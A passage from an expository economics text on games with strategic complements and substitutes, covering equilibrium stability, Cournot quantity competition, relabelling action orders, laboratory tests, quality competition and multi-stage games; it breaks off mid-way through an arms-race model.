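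Stability also bears on how an equilibrium changes when a parameter rises. In the search model, the subsidy of 0.048 lowered the unstable middle equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.4. *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* (Echenique, 2002) shows more generally that if a parameter is complementary to players' actions, as a subsidy is, an equilibrium that changes continuously with the parameter but fails to rise must be unstable at some value of the parameter.

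The reason is easiest to see when the equilibrium falls throughout. Let e(t) be the equilibrium at parameter t, and let t′ be slightly higher than t, so that e(t′) is slightly below e(t). At t, the best response to e(t) is e(t) itself. At t′, it is at least as high, because raising the parameter raises best responses. Now suppose the parameter is t′ and a small disturbance moves play from e(t′) up to e(t). By monotone convergence, play then rises or stays put, so it never returns to e(t′). By continuity, an arbitrarily small disturbance is enough for this to happen.

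Continuity is essential to this argument. A prediction that the cutoff is 1 without the subsidy and 0.06 with it jumps from one stable equilibrium to another, so the theorem does not apply to it. Best-response adjustment would not produce this fall, since it can only lead upward after the subsidy begins.

The idea that stability can determine the direction of change goes back to Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle, which he applied to models with a single variable. An economist who expects to observe only stable equilibria can use it to predict that they will rise with the parameter, without knowing which one people are playing. Echenique also shows that, under some conditions, an equilibrium rises with the parameter exactly when it is stable. *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (Echenique 2004) proves a weaker version, in which only some predictions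 that fail to rise with the parameter must involve unstable equilibria. Under additional regularity conditions, predictions that do rise select stable ones.

### Why mixed equilibria do not last

The effort game also has equilibria in which the partners randomise. In one, each chooses 3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the average effort is 2.5. Against this average, efforts of 1, 2 and 3 all earn 2, so each partner is willing to randomise.

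Now suppose both partners expect slightly more of each other, say an average of 2.52. An effort of 3 then earns 2.06, an effort of 2 earns 2.04 and an effort of 1 earns 2.02, so both choose 3. Each sees the other choose 3, so neither has reason to expect less in the next round, and both keep choosing 3. If they had expected slightly less than 2.5, both would have chosen 1 and ended up at (1, 1).

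Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove that this happens in general, under four assumptions:

- Payoffs have strictly increasing differences, so the gain from a higher action always grows when others do more.
- At least two players randomise in the equilibrium.
- Players are myopic and choose a best response to their current beliefs in each round.
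- If players see others act at least as high as anything they had thought possible, their beliefs do not shift downward.

The proof uses the same argument as the example. Suppose players' beliefs put slightly more weight on the others' largest best responses than the mixed equilibrium does. Because increasing differences are strict, every player's best response is now at least as high as their largest best response before. Players therefore observe actions at least as high as any they had thought possible. Their beliefs do not fall, so their actions stay high, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. Beliefs therefore never return to the neighbourhood of the mixed equilibrium.

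The fourth assumption holds for best-response dynamics, for fictitious play with finitely many actions, and for Bayesian players who can rank their opponents' possible strategies from lowest to highest. Strictness is needed because a player whose payoff did not depend on the others' actions could keep randomising. Vives and Vravosinos cite this theorem as their reason for studying only pure equilibria.

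A common defence of mixed equilibria is that nobody literally randomises. John Harsanyi showed that if each player's payoffs include small private differences, such as a partner's mood that day, everyone can strictly prefer one action while the overall frequencies remain close to those of the mixed equilibrium. Echenique and Edlin show that a disturbance to beliefs of any given size still drives players away from such an equilibrium if the private differences are small enough. But they cite work by William Sandholm on symmetric two-player games, in which best-response dynamics return to the equilibrium when the disturbance is small relative to the private differences.

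## Firms choosing quantities: what happens when actions are substitutes

When firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, each usually wants to produce less if it expects the others to produce more. Suppose that n firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the others produce R in total, a firm that produces q earns q(12 − q − R). The cross-derivative is −1, so the firms' actions are strategic substitutes. A firm's best response is (12 − R)/2, or 0 if R is above 12. Since this never exceeds 6, only outputs from 0 to 6 matter. (The formula lets the price fall below zero, as if the firms had to pay someone to take a surplus away.)

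In the only equilibrium, each firm produces 12/(n + 1). The table shows each firm's output when all start at the same output and then, in every round, respond to what the others produced in the previous round.

| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0 | 2.91 |
| Equilibrium | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |

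With two firms, each firm's output converges to 4, and with three it alternates between 0 and 6 forever. With four firms, the equilibrium output is 2.4 each. If each firm produces d more than that, any one firm's three rivals together produce 3d more than in equilibrium, so its best response is 1.5d below 2.4. The deviation changes sign and grows by half each round, until these firms also alternate between 0 and 6. If the game were supermodular, its unique equilibrium would be globally stable.

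R. D. Theocharis published the general result in 1960. With linear demand and constant marginal costs, a firm's best response falls by half a unit for every extra unit the others produce. Each round therefore halves the differences between firms' outputs, but multiplies the gap between total output and its equilibrium level by −(n − 1)/2. That factor is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. Tord Palander had stated the same condition in 1939, as Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz recount in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*. They also show that, because outputs cannot fall below zero, more than four identical firms converge to the equilibrium if their initial outputs add up to exactly the equilibrium total. From any other starting point, the firms end up alternating between producing nothing and each producing the monopoly output.

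The instability depends on firms moving all the way to their best responses at the same time. If the four firms move only halfway, a common deviation of d becomes (d − 1.5d)/2 = −0.25d, and they converge quickly to equilibrium. The instability also depends on constant marginal costs. In *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, Puu (2008) objects that a firm with constant marginal costs could grow without limit, so adding such firms does not turn a market of a few large firms into one of many small firms. He gives firms capacity limits that shrink as the number of firms grows, and the equilibrium then stays stable.

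Rising marginal costs have a similar effect in the linear game. Suppose each of n firms has costs of nq²/2, so that the industry's cost of producing a given total in equal shares doesn't depend on n. The best response becomes (12 − R)/(n + 2), and each round multiplies a common deviation by −(n − 1)/(n + 2), which is always less than 1 in absolute value.

### Reversing one firm's order

With two firms, the game with no costs becomes supermodular if we redefine firm 2's action. Let r = 6 − q₂ be the amount by which firm 2 cuts its output below 6, so a larger cut is a higher action. Firm 1 earns q₁(6 − q₁ + r) and firm 2 earns (6 − r)(6 + r − q₁). Both cross-derivatives are now +1. The best responses are (6 + r)/2 for firm 1 and q₁/2 for firm 2, and each rises with the other firm's action. They meet at q₁ = 4 and r = 2, the same equilibrium as before.

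All the earlier theorems now apply. Elimination first removes outputs below 3, then those above 4.5, then those below 3.75. Eventually only 4 remains, so adaptive dynamics also lead to 4.

However, the theorems now apply to the reversed order. If firm 1's costs fall, they imply that firm 1 produces more and firm 2 produces less. But if demand grows so that the price is 15 minus total output, both firms produce 5 instead of 4. In the reversed order, firm 1's action has risen and firm 2's has fallen, so the theorem on rising parameters does not cover this case.

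Reversing the order also changes which equilibria count as the largest and smallest. Suppose that producing q units costs 8q − (2/3)q², so each extra unit costs less than the one before. A firm's best response is now 6 minus 1.5 times its rival's output, or 0 if that is negative. The three equilibria have outputs of (6, 0), (2.4, 2.4) and (0, 6). In the reversed order, (6, 0) is the largest and (0, 6) is the smallest, so elimination removes nothing. Firm 1 earns 12, 1.92 and 0 in these equilibria, and firm 2 earns 0, 1.92 and 12.

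The middle equilibrium is unstable. If firm 1 produces 0.1 above its equilibrium quantity, firm 2 responds by producing 0.15 below its own, firm 1 then produces 0.225 above, and so on until firm 2 produces nothing.

### Why reversal fails for three firms

Reversing the order on one firm's actions changes the sign of the cross-derivatives between its action and every other firm's. Reversing the order for two firms changes the sign between them twice, so they remain substitutes. Making every pair complements therefore requires reversing the order for exactly one firm in each pair. This is impossible when three firms all compete with one another, because at least two of them are either both reversed or both unchanged, and those two remain substitutes.

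In *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, Neary (2026) studies games on networks where each player has two actions and a link joins two players if either one's action affects the other's incentives. Neary finds that swapping the labels of some players' actions can turn substitutes into complements, or the reverse, if and only if the network is *bipartite*, meaning that the players divide into two groups and every link runs from one group to the other. Swapping the labels of everyone in one group is then enough.

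A network is bipartite exactly when it contains no closed loop with an odd number of players. Three firms that all compete with one another form such a loop. If firms 1 and 3 sold in separate towns and only firm 2 competed with both, there would be no loop, and reversing the order of firm 2's quantities would be enough to make the game supermodular. The argument also covers firms that choose among more than two quantities, because it works whenever each player's actions form a chain.

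Neary also proves that a network is bipartite if and only if every two-action game with strategic substitutes on it has a pure equilibrium. If the network is bipartite, swapping the labels of the two actions for the players on one side turns the game into one with complements. That game has a pure equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the original game once the old labels are restored. If the network is not bipartite, it has a loop of odd length, and Neary constructs a game on it with no pure equilibrium.

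Neary's construction might describe three shops deciding whether to open on Sundays. A closed shop earns 0. An open shop earns 1.5, minus 2 if its main rival opens and minus 1 if the third shop opens. Shop 1's main rival is shop 3, shop 2's is shop 1, and shop 3's is shop 2. Each shop wants to open exactly when its main rival stays closed, whatever the third shop does. In a pure equilibrium, each shop would therefore have to make the opposite choice from its main rival, which is impossible in a loop of three. In a larger network, Neary sets the payoffs so that everyone outside the loop prefers the lower action whatever the others do. Under the theorem, particular games on such networks can still have pure equilibria, as the game between the three quantity-setting firms does.

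Relabelling changes only the names of actions, so best responses and equilibria correspond one to one. Neary suspects that results about learning also carry over. They do for adaptive dynamics, because the definition depends only on the range of each player's recent actions, and reversing the order of the actions does not change that range.

### Choosing the order afterwards

No other order works for the three firms either, even one on whole profiles that does not come from ranking each firm's outputs. Suppose some order made the set of profiles a complete lattice and best responses increasing. Let x be the profile where everyone produces 0 and y the profile where everyone produces 6. Each is the best response to the other, so B(x ∧ y) is at or below both B(x) = y and B(y) = x, and therefore at or below x ∧ y. By Tarski's theorem, there is then an equilibrium at or below x ∧ y. By the same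 argument, there is an equilibrium at or above x ∨ y. These equilibria are distinct because x and y differ, which contradicts the fact that the game has only one equilibrium.

This is one half of Echenique's characterisation (2004). The other half is that any game with two or more pure equilibria has complementarities under an order built around two of them, which leads to an objection to the whole theory. Apart from knife-edge cases, every two-player game with two actions each either has no pure equilibrium, like matching pennies, or has complementarities under some order.

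Vives and Vravosinos describe a choice between two views of the order on actions. If the order is part of the game's description, the class of games with complementarities is fairly narrow and excludes quantity competition among three firms. If the analyst may choose the order after finding the equilibria, most games qualify, but complementarity then predicts very little. Choosing a different order does not always narrow the predictions. Echenique shows that in a simple coordination game with two players and two actions, every suitable order makes one equilibrium the lowest action profile and the other the highest, so the bounds exclude nothing.

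The best answer to this objection is that the order on actions must come from the problem, as when an economist ranks prices or quantities before solving the game. An order built from the equilibria cannot help anyone find them. Reversing one firm's order in a duopoly is acceptable because it requires no knowledge of the equilibrium, and the resulting bounds are still in units of output. Echenique also sees value in the theory, and compares complementarity to compactness, which is a powerful tool in mathematics even though most spaces can be made compact.

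Predictions about change also restrict the choice of order. Suppose a new tax moves the equilibrium from e to e′, but at some other profile it moves players' best response from e′ to e. The two changes cannot both be increases under the same order. So an analyst who can choose any order still cannot always explain a shift in equilibrium as the effect of a parameter that raises best responses.

### What holds without relabelling

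In the quantity game, a firm's profit depends on its rivals' outputs only through their sum. Vives and Vravosinos report that such a game, with any number of players, has a pure equilibrium if each player chooses a single number and best responses fall as the sum of the others' choices rises. Best responses may jump down, as long as both ends of the jump are best responses. In 1985, William Novshek, and separately Rodrigo Bamón and Jean Frayssé, used this idea to prove that an equilibrium exists when firms compete in quantities.

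For linear demand there is a short proof. Let Q be total output and consider the function

P(q) = 12Q − Σᵢ qᵢ² − Σᵢ<ⱼ qᵢqⱼ.

When one firm changes its output and the others do not, P changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. The profile where P is highest is therefore an equilibrium, because no firm can gain by changing its output alone. If firms take turns choosing their most profitable output, each change raises P, and their outputs converge to the equilibrium for any number of firms. For example, three firms that start at zero choose 6, 3, 1.5, 3.75, 3.375, 2.44 and so on, approaching 3. Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, finds a counterpart to P for a wider class of games in which each player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through a single number.

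The equilibrium is unique if, in addition, each firm's best response falls by less than one unit for each unit its rivals add to their combined output. Suppose there were two equilibria, labeled so that total output in the second is at least as high as in the first. Some firm must produce more in the second, say by d. Since the total is no lower, its rivals have cut their combined output by at most d. Its best response to such a cut rises by less than d, which contradicts its increase of d. In the linear game, best responses fall by half a unit, so the condition holds. In the duopoly with falling marginal costs, they fall by 1.5 units, and there are three equilibria.

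A unique equilibrium makes a game with complements dominance-solvable, but a game with substitutes must meet a stronger condition. *A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (Zimper, 2007) proves that a game with strategic substitutes is dominance-solvable if and only if the best-response function applied twice, B(B(x)), has a unique fixed point.

B reverses the order, so applying it twice restores the order and gives an increasing function. If all remaining profiles lie between L and H, one round of elimination leaves those between B(H) and B(L), and a second leaves those between B(B(L)) and B(B(H)). Every two rounds therefore work like one round in a supermodular game, with B applied twice in place of B. The bounds converge to the smallest and largest fixed points of B applied twice. These need not be equilibria, because a profile that returns to itself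 after two applications of B may belong to a cycle.

| Firms | Best response to a common output q | Applied twice | Common outputs that return after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 − q/2 | 3 + q/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 − q | q | all from 0 to 6 |
| 4 | 6 − 1.5q, or 0 if negative | steeper than q near 2.4 | 0, 2.4 and 6 |

With two firms, repeatedly eliminating dominated outputs leaves each firm with an output of 4. With three or four firms, elimination cannot remove any output from 0 to 6, because a firm's best output is 6 if it expects its rivals to produce nothing and 0 if it expects them to produce 6 each.

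Cycles can also prevent coordination when nobody is large enough to affect the price. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2009), in *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts*, study economies with a continuum of small agents, such as farmers who decide how much to grow before they know the price. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total crop, and farmers together grow half a unit for each unit of price they expect. If they always expect last year's price and begin with a crop of zero, later crops are 6, 3, 4.5 and so on, converging to 4, just like each duopolist's output. If they instead grow two units for each unit of price, up to a capacity of 12, the only equilibrium crop is 8, but starting from zero, their crops alternate between 12 and 0.

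Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni compare several tests of whether agents could reason their way to an equilibrium. In some tests, all agents hold the same expectation, while in others, expectations differ between agents or take the form of probabilities. With substitutes, the equilibrium is unique and passes every test if there is no cycle of length two. If there is one, the tests can give different sets of outcomes.

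### Quantities in the laboratory

Cox and Walker (1998), in *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, tested whether people in a two-firm market learn to play an equilibrium, and whether its stability matters. They used markets with constant and with decreasing marginal costs. According to EconPort's *Experiments on Cournot Competition*, some subjects faced the same opponent throughout and others faced randomly chosen opponents.

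One type of market had a single equilibrium, which was stable and had both firms producing, as in the linear duopoly. The other type had three equilibria, much like the example with falling marginal costs. The one with both firms producing was unstable, and the two at the boundary of the available outputs were stable. In the first type, most subjects chose the equilibrium quantity after a few periods, and deviations were very small. In the second, subjects seldom chose any of the equilibrium quantities. The way they changed their quantities when out of equilibrium did not fit the learning models that Cox and Walker tested.

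Chen and Gazzale (2004) point out in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* that both types of market are supermodular once we reverse the order on one firm's quantities. They take the results as a sign that convergence requires uniqueness as well as supermodularity. The theory predicts convergence only in the first type of market, where its bounds pin down a single outcome. In the second, the bounds allow a wide range. The boundary equilibria are stable under best responses, but this did not make them attractive to subjects. One possible reason is that in an equilibrium like (6, 0), one subject has to accept earning nothing, and the payoffs do not indicate which one.

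Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested Theocharis's prediction with 48 subjects in groups of four, over 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1, so the equilibrium total was 79.2. Subjects had an on-screen calculator that could find their best response. If everyone always chose it, total output should eventually have swung between 0 and 198. In half the groups, everyone could revise every period. In the other half, each subject had a one-third chance each period of having to keep their old quantity, which in theory makes best responses converge.

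The swings never appeared. Average total output over the last 35 periods was 82.8 in the groups that could always revise and 84.3 in the others. Output also became steadier. In the groups that could always revise, the standard deviation of total output over time fell from 13.6 in the first half of the experiment to 8.2 in the second.

Subjects in these groups moved exactly to their best response only about 5% of the time. In about half of the cases they moved towards it but less than 80% of the way, and in about a fifth they moved away from it. Huck and colleagues' estimates suggest that subjects mixed best responses with imitation of the other firms' average output. If the best response has weight α and all firms deviate from equilibrium by d, their deviation in the next period is (1 − 2.5α)d, so deviations shrink as long as α is below 0.8.

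Huck and colleagues note that Cox and Walker, unlike them, found a clear difference between stable and unstable markets, and they call for further experiments to explain why the results differ. Part of the explanation may be that adjusting gradually removes only one of the two kinds of instability. As shown above, four firms that move halfway to their best responses converge. In the duopoly with falling marginal costs, suppose that firm 1 produces d too much and firm 2 produces d too little. Their best responses are 1.5d too much and 1.5d too little, so moving halfway takes each firm from d to 1.25d away from the equilibrium.

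## Choosing quality: complementarity inside a firm and between rivals

A firm that improves its products usually has to change other things too, such as its machines and stock levels. Milgrom and Roberts came to supermodular games through a study of modern manufacturing, in which they modelled a firm's choices of technology, organisation, product design and price, and showed that its profit was supermodular in these choices. Flexible machines, which workers can quickly switch between products, make it cheaper to redesign products often and to make them in small batches. Small batches leave less stock, so a redesign makes fewer old goods obsolete. Better quality means fewer defects, so the firm needs less spare stock to replace faulty goods.

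Suppose a firm can install up to two flexible production lines and redesign its product up to twice a year. With x lines and y redesigns, its profit changes by 4xy − cx − 3y, where c is the cost of a line. When c is 6, every change loses money, so the firm keeps its old methods. The table shows the change in profit after c falls to 3.

| Flexible lines | No redesigns | 1 redesign | 2 redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
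| 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −6 | −1 | 4 |

The best plan is now two lines and two redesigns. Redesigns cost as much as before, but the firm makes more of them because it has machines that make them worthwhile. This follows from Topkis's theorem, with the firm's whole plan as the action and the fall in c as the parameter. Cheaper lines raise the return to installing lines and leave the return to redesigns unchanged. Since profit is also supermodular in the plan, no part of the largest best plan can fall. The theorem needs every pair of decisions to be complements. If lines and redesigns both reduced the need for a third activity, such as keeping spare stock, the firm would do less of that activity. (Counting low stock as the higher action turns this into complementarity.)

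Whether two decisions are complements is partly an empirical matter. Jung (2001), in *Are Product Innovation and Flexible Technology Complements?*, studies a monopolist that chooses its technology, innovation and price before it knows demand. Flexible machines reduce the fixed cost of innovating, but only sometimes raise the expected gain from selling the improved product. Total profit therefore need not be supermodular, even if the saving in fixed costs is large.

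### One profit, several managers

Suppose one manager chooses the number of lines, another chooses the number of redesigns, and both want to maximize the firm's profit. Each manager's best response is 0 if the other chooses 0, and 2 if the other chooses 1 or 2. The optimum, (2, 2), is an equilibrium because neither manager can improve on the highest possible profit. But (0, 0) is also an equilibrium. If the managers start there, neither will move alone, and even a joint step to (1, 1) lowers profit by 2. The partners choosing effort could also get stuck at a bad equilibrium, but each of them cared only about their own payoff, whereas these managers have no conflict of interest.

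If the managers take turns, each switch raises the firm's profit, so they must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts point out that if there is only one equilibrium, it is the firm's optimum, and any adaptive process leads to it without explicit coordination. If there are several, someone may have to coordinate the change. In the example, head office only needs to order the first manager to install one line. The second manager then responds with two redesigns, and the first installs another line.

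The largest equilibrium is not always the best, even though the managers share one payoff. When a line costs 6, (2, 2) is also an equilibrium, but the firm earns 2 less there than at (0, 0). The managers could then be stuck with too much modern equipment. The earlier ranking of equilibria doesn't apply here because it required positive spillovers, and a redesign without flexible lines only costs the firm money.

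If profit is smooth and jointly concave in all decisions, and each manager chooses from an interval, then a plan that no manager can improve alone is optimal. But profit may not be jointly concave when complementarity is strong. If the two managers could choose any amounts from 0 to 2, raising both from 0 to x would change profit by 4x² − 6x, so profit would first fall and then rise.

Milgrom and Roberts then let several firms compete, each with one manager who sets the price and others who make decisions such as the choice of technology. They state that the game among all the managers is supermodular if demand is linear and costs meet certain conditions. However, this holds only if the technology does not affect the cost of an extra unit of output. In the earlier price game, firm 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units. If a machine cuts firm 1's unit cost by 1, it saves 1 on every unit sold, so it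 is worth more when firm 2 charges more and less when firm 1 charges more. The machine is therefore a complement to firm 2's price and a substitute for firm 1's price. Since the two prices are complements, no reversal of orders can make every pair complements, and the same was true of the three quantity-setting firms.

### Rivals who choose quality before price

Competing firms often have to choose product quality long before they set prices. Suppose two firms each choose a quality, observe both qualities, and then choose prices. Developing a product of quality q costs q²/2, and production costs nothing. Each of 100 buyers buys at most one unit. A buyer with taste θ values a product of quality q at θq, and tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

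To find out how the firms choose quality, we first work out what they will charge. Let h be the higher quality and l the lower one. The buyer who is indifferent between the two products has taste (p_H − p_L)/(h − l), and the buyer who is indifferent between the lower-quality product and buying nothing has taste p_L/l. These two tastes determine each firm's sales. The equilibrium prices are

p_H = 2h(h − l)/(4h − l) and p_L = l(h − l)/(4h − l),

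and the firms' revenues are

R_H = 400h²(h − l)/(4h − l)² and R_L = 100hl(h − l)/(4h − l)².

If both firms choose the same quality, competition drives prices and revenues to zero. As long as h stays above l, the cross-derivatives of revenue with respect to the two qualities are

800hl(5h + l)/(4h − l)⁴ for the higher-quality firm and 200hl(8h + 7l)/(4h − l)⁴ for the lower-quality one.

Both are positive, so qualities are strategic complements in this range. In equilibrium, one firm chooses a quality of about 25.3 and the other about 4.8.

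Petropoulou (2008), in *International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners' Dilemma*, finds the same pattern when better quality raises unit cost rather than development cost. She explains that a rise in the lower quality narrows the gap between the products and intensifies price competition, so the higher-quality firm raises its own quality to restore part of the gap. A rise in the higher quality widens the gap, which lets the lower-quality firm improve its product without setting off as much price competition.

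This explains an effect of minimum quality standards that Ronnen (1991) studies in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, using a model with development costs. A standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve its product. The higher-quality firm already meets the standard, but it also improves its product to soften price competition. In the example, a minimum quality of 8 raises the two qualities from 4.8 and 25.3 to 8 and 26.0. The price of the better product still falls, from 10.8 to 9.7, and the number of buyers served rises from about 79 to 81. Total surplus, the buyers' gains plus the firms' profits, rises from 692 to 726. Ronnen shows more generally that a well-chosen standard increases welfare.

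### When a firm overtakes its rival

So far, the same firm has always had the better product. Petropoulou notes that economists commonly decide in advance which firm that is. But a firm can choose a quality above or below its rival's, and the table compares the best choice on each side.

| Rival's quality | Best higher quality | Profit | Best lower quality | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.4 | 242 | 2.2 | 7 |
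| 10 | 26.5 | 152 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 28.4 | 41 | 4.1 | 13 |
| 20 | 30.8 | −90 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 25 | 33.4 | −240 | 4.8 | 15 |

Both columns of qualities rise, as the cross-derivatives imply. But when the rival's quality passes about 16, the firm does better by offering the lower quality, so its best response drops from about 29 to about 4.

Increasing differences therefore cannot hold over the whole range. Raising one's own quality from 5 to 30 increases revenue by about 575 if the rival's quality is 10, but by only 333 if the rival's quality is 20. The improvement adds 437.5 to development costs, so it is worthwhile only in the first case. Single crossing therefore fails too, so taking logarithms or otherwise rescaling profits does not help. Reversing the order of one firm's qualities does not help either, because best responses would then fall except at the jump.

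With a downward jump, Tarski's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and there may be none, as in the price game with loyal customers. The quality game still has two, (25.3, 4.8) and (4.8, 25.3). The stability results can fail as well. If both firms start at 10 and keep revising at the same time, they both move to 26.5 and then to 4.9. From then on, they alternate between about 25.3 and 4.8, always choosing the same quality and earning no revenue.

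The theory still applies to the part of the game in which firm 1 chooses only qualities above 16 and firm 2 only those below 16. With this restriction, the ranking is fixed, the game is supermodular, and it has a single equilibrium at (25.3, 4.8). This is also an equilibrium of the full game if neither firm would gain by leaving its range, and the table shows that neither would.

The result also depends on buyers having different tastes. In *Quality Competition in a Winner-Take-All Market* (Riordan, 2006), all buyers are identical, so the firm with the better product serves all of them at a price equal to the difference in quality. If improving quality by q costs q²/2 and the firms start out equal, firm 1 earns max(0, q₁ − q₂) − q₁²/2. Its best response is 1 if the rival chooses less than 1/2, and 0 if the rival chooses more. The best response never rises with the rival's choice, so qualities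 are substitutes throughout, and reversing the order of one firm's qualities makes the game supermodular. The largest and smallest equilibria are then the two in which one firm chooses 1 and the other 0, with many equilibria between them. If one firm starts with an advantage of 0.1, Riordan finds two pure equilibria and nine mixed ones.

### When quantities follow quality

The form of competition in the second stage also matters. Valletti (2000) studies firms that first pay to develop quality and then choose quantities instead of prices. In the example with 100 buyers, the revenues become

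R_H = 100h(2h − l)²/(4h − l)² and R_L = 100h²l/(4h − l)².

The cross-derivative is 800hl(h − l)/(4h − l)⁴ for the higher-quality firm and −200hl(8h + l)/(4h − l)⁴ for the other. So even with the ranking fixed, only the higher-quality firm responds to a better rival by improving its own product. When h rises, the higher-quality firm sells more, and the lower-quality firm sells fewer units at a lower price. Under price competition, the lower-quality firm could raise its price. Reversing the order on one firm's choices changes both signs, so they remain opposite and the game is still not supermodular.

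Valletti finds that a mild minimum standard unambiguously reduces welfare in this setting. In the example, the equilibrium qualities are 25.2 and 9.0. A minimum of 10 hardly changes the higher quality but shifts some buyers from the better product to the worse one, and total surplus falls from 624 to 620. So whether a regulator should impose a mild standard can depend on whether firms later compete in prices or in quantities.

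### Folding payoffs back to the first stage

Economists analyse a game with stages by folding back, which means solving the last stage first and then using its equilibrium payoffs as the payoffs of the stage before. In the quality game, prices are complements for any given pair of different qualities, but folding back produces a first stage without increasing differences.

The machine in the price game is a simpler example. Each firm has a unit cost of 3 and can install a machine that cuts it to 0 before the firms set prices. Installing one raises a firm's profit from 18 to 38.72 if the rival has no machine, a gain of 20.72, and from 13.52 to 32 if the rival has one, a gain of 18.48. The gain is smaller in the second case because a rival with a machine charges a lower price, so the firm has fewer sales on which to save costs. Machines are therefore substitutes in the first stage even though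 prices are complements in the second. If a machine costs 19.5, exactly one firm installs it in a pure equilibrium. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) uses a result on strategic substitutes to study when a firm with lower costs or better quality extends its lead.

Folding back is safe when there is only one decision-maker. Let f(x, y) be supermodular in all its variables together, and let V(y) be its highest value over x. If x is the best choice at y and x′ is the best choice at y′, then

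V(y) + V(y′) = f(x, y) + f(x′, y′) ≤ f(x ∧ x′, y ∧ y′) + f(x ∨ x′, y ∨ y′) ≤ V(y ∧ y′) + V(y ∨ y′).

So V is supermodular too. A firm whose decisions are complements can therefore make them in stages without losing the complementarity. As Vives notes, the weaker conditions that restrict only the signs of gains may not hold after such a step. Rivals complicate this further, because a player's first choice also changes what the others do later.

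Vives (2006), in *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, gives conditions under which complementarity survives. Vives and Vravosinos state them for two stages:

- Each player's payoff has increasing differences in every pair of variables, including one from each stage.
- Each player's payoff is increasing and convex in the others' second-stage actions.
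- The others' second-stage equilibrium actions are supermodular in the first-stage actions.

The last two conditions concern the indirect effect of a first-stage action. A player who raises this action induces the others to do more later, and benefits from their response. The third condition ensures that this response is at least as large when the others have also raised their first-stage actions. Convexity ensures that each extra unit of the response is worth at least as much to the player as the one before.

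Advertising can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose production costs nothing and a campaign adds 3 to a firm's sales at every price without affecting its rival's demand. If the rival does not advertise, a campaign raises the firm's profit from 32 to 46.08, a gain of 14.08. If the rival advertises, the gain is 14.72, because the rival's price is higher. The machine fails the first condition, since a lower unit cost makes a high price less attractive.

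The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the quality game, an increase in the lower-quality firm's quality reduces the higher-quality firm's incentive to raise its price, which violates the first condition. The two qualities are still complements as long as the firms' quality ranking is fixed.

In longer games, complementarity can turn into substitutability over time. Vives and Vravosinos report a model by Byoung Jun and Vives in which two firms compete in prices over an infinite horizon. If changing prices is costly, a firm that raises its price today leads its rival to raise its price tomorrow. If changing output is costly instead, the rival lowers its price tomorrow. Watanabe and Yamashita add that a game with complementarities in every stage may have no pure-strategy equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state.

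### Plans for every contingency

Checking the conditions for a supermodular game on complete strategies would avoid folding back, but Echenique finds in *Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities* (2004) that surprisingly few games with stages meet them. A complete strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise. Echenique proves that if a game has complementarities in this sense, its subgame-perfect equilibria form a non-empty complete lattice. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies are also an equilibrium from every later point in the game.)

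Feng and Sabarwal (2019), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2×2 Games*, study games in which two players each choose a low or a high action, observe the result, and choose again. A strategy has five parts: a first action, and a second action for each of the four possible results. Echenique's definition of strategic complements requires quasi-supermodularity and single crossing, which are weaker than supermodularity and increasing differences because they restrict only the signs of payoff differences. Feng and Sabarwal prove that the set of games that meet this definition has measure zero, so a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never qualify.

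To see why, consider what player 1 plans to do if player 1 starts low and player 2 starts high.

- If player 2 starts low instead, the situation never arises, so planning the high action is exactly as good as planning the low one. By single crossing, planning the high action must still be at least as good when player 2 starts high.
- If player 1 starts high instead, the situation also never arises, and again the two plans are equally good. If the high action were strictly better when player 1 starts low, quasi-supermodularity would require it to be strictly better when player 1 starts high, which it is not.

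Player 1 must therefore be exactly indifferent between the high and low actions, and a tiny change in payoffs would break the tie.

The problem comes more from the definition than from the stages. Feng and Sabarwal show that infinitely more games qualify if only best responses are required to rise (the set of such games has infinite measure), and that the subgame-perfect equilibria still form a complete lattice when the second-stage games also have complementarities. In one of their examples, every player has a dominant action in the first stage and in three of the four second-stage games, and the fourth is an ordinary coordination game. Best responses rise, but the payoffs violate quasi-supermodularity.

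### Committing to a whole path

The arms race of Milgrom and Roberts also extends over many periods, but it remains supermodular because the countries choose *open-loop* strategies. Each country commits at the start to a whole path of weapons stocks and does not react to what the other builds. Let xₙ(t) be country n's stock in period t, and let a share δ of its weapons wear out each period. To follow its path, the country must build

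Iₙ(t) = xₙ(t) − (1 − δ)xₙ(t − 1).

With a discount factor β and a rival m, its payoff is

Σₜ βᵗ[B(xₙ(t) − xₘ(t)) − C(Iₙ(t))],

where B is the benefit of being ahead, which is increasing and concave, and C is the cost of building, which is increasing and convex.

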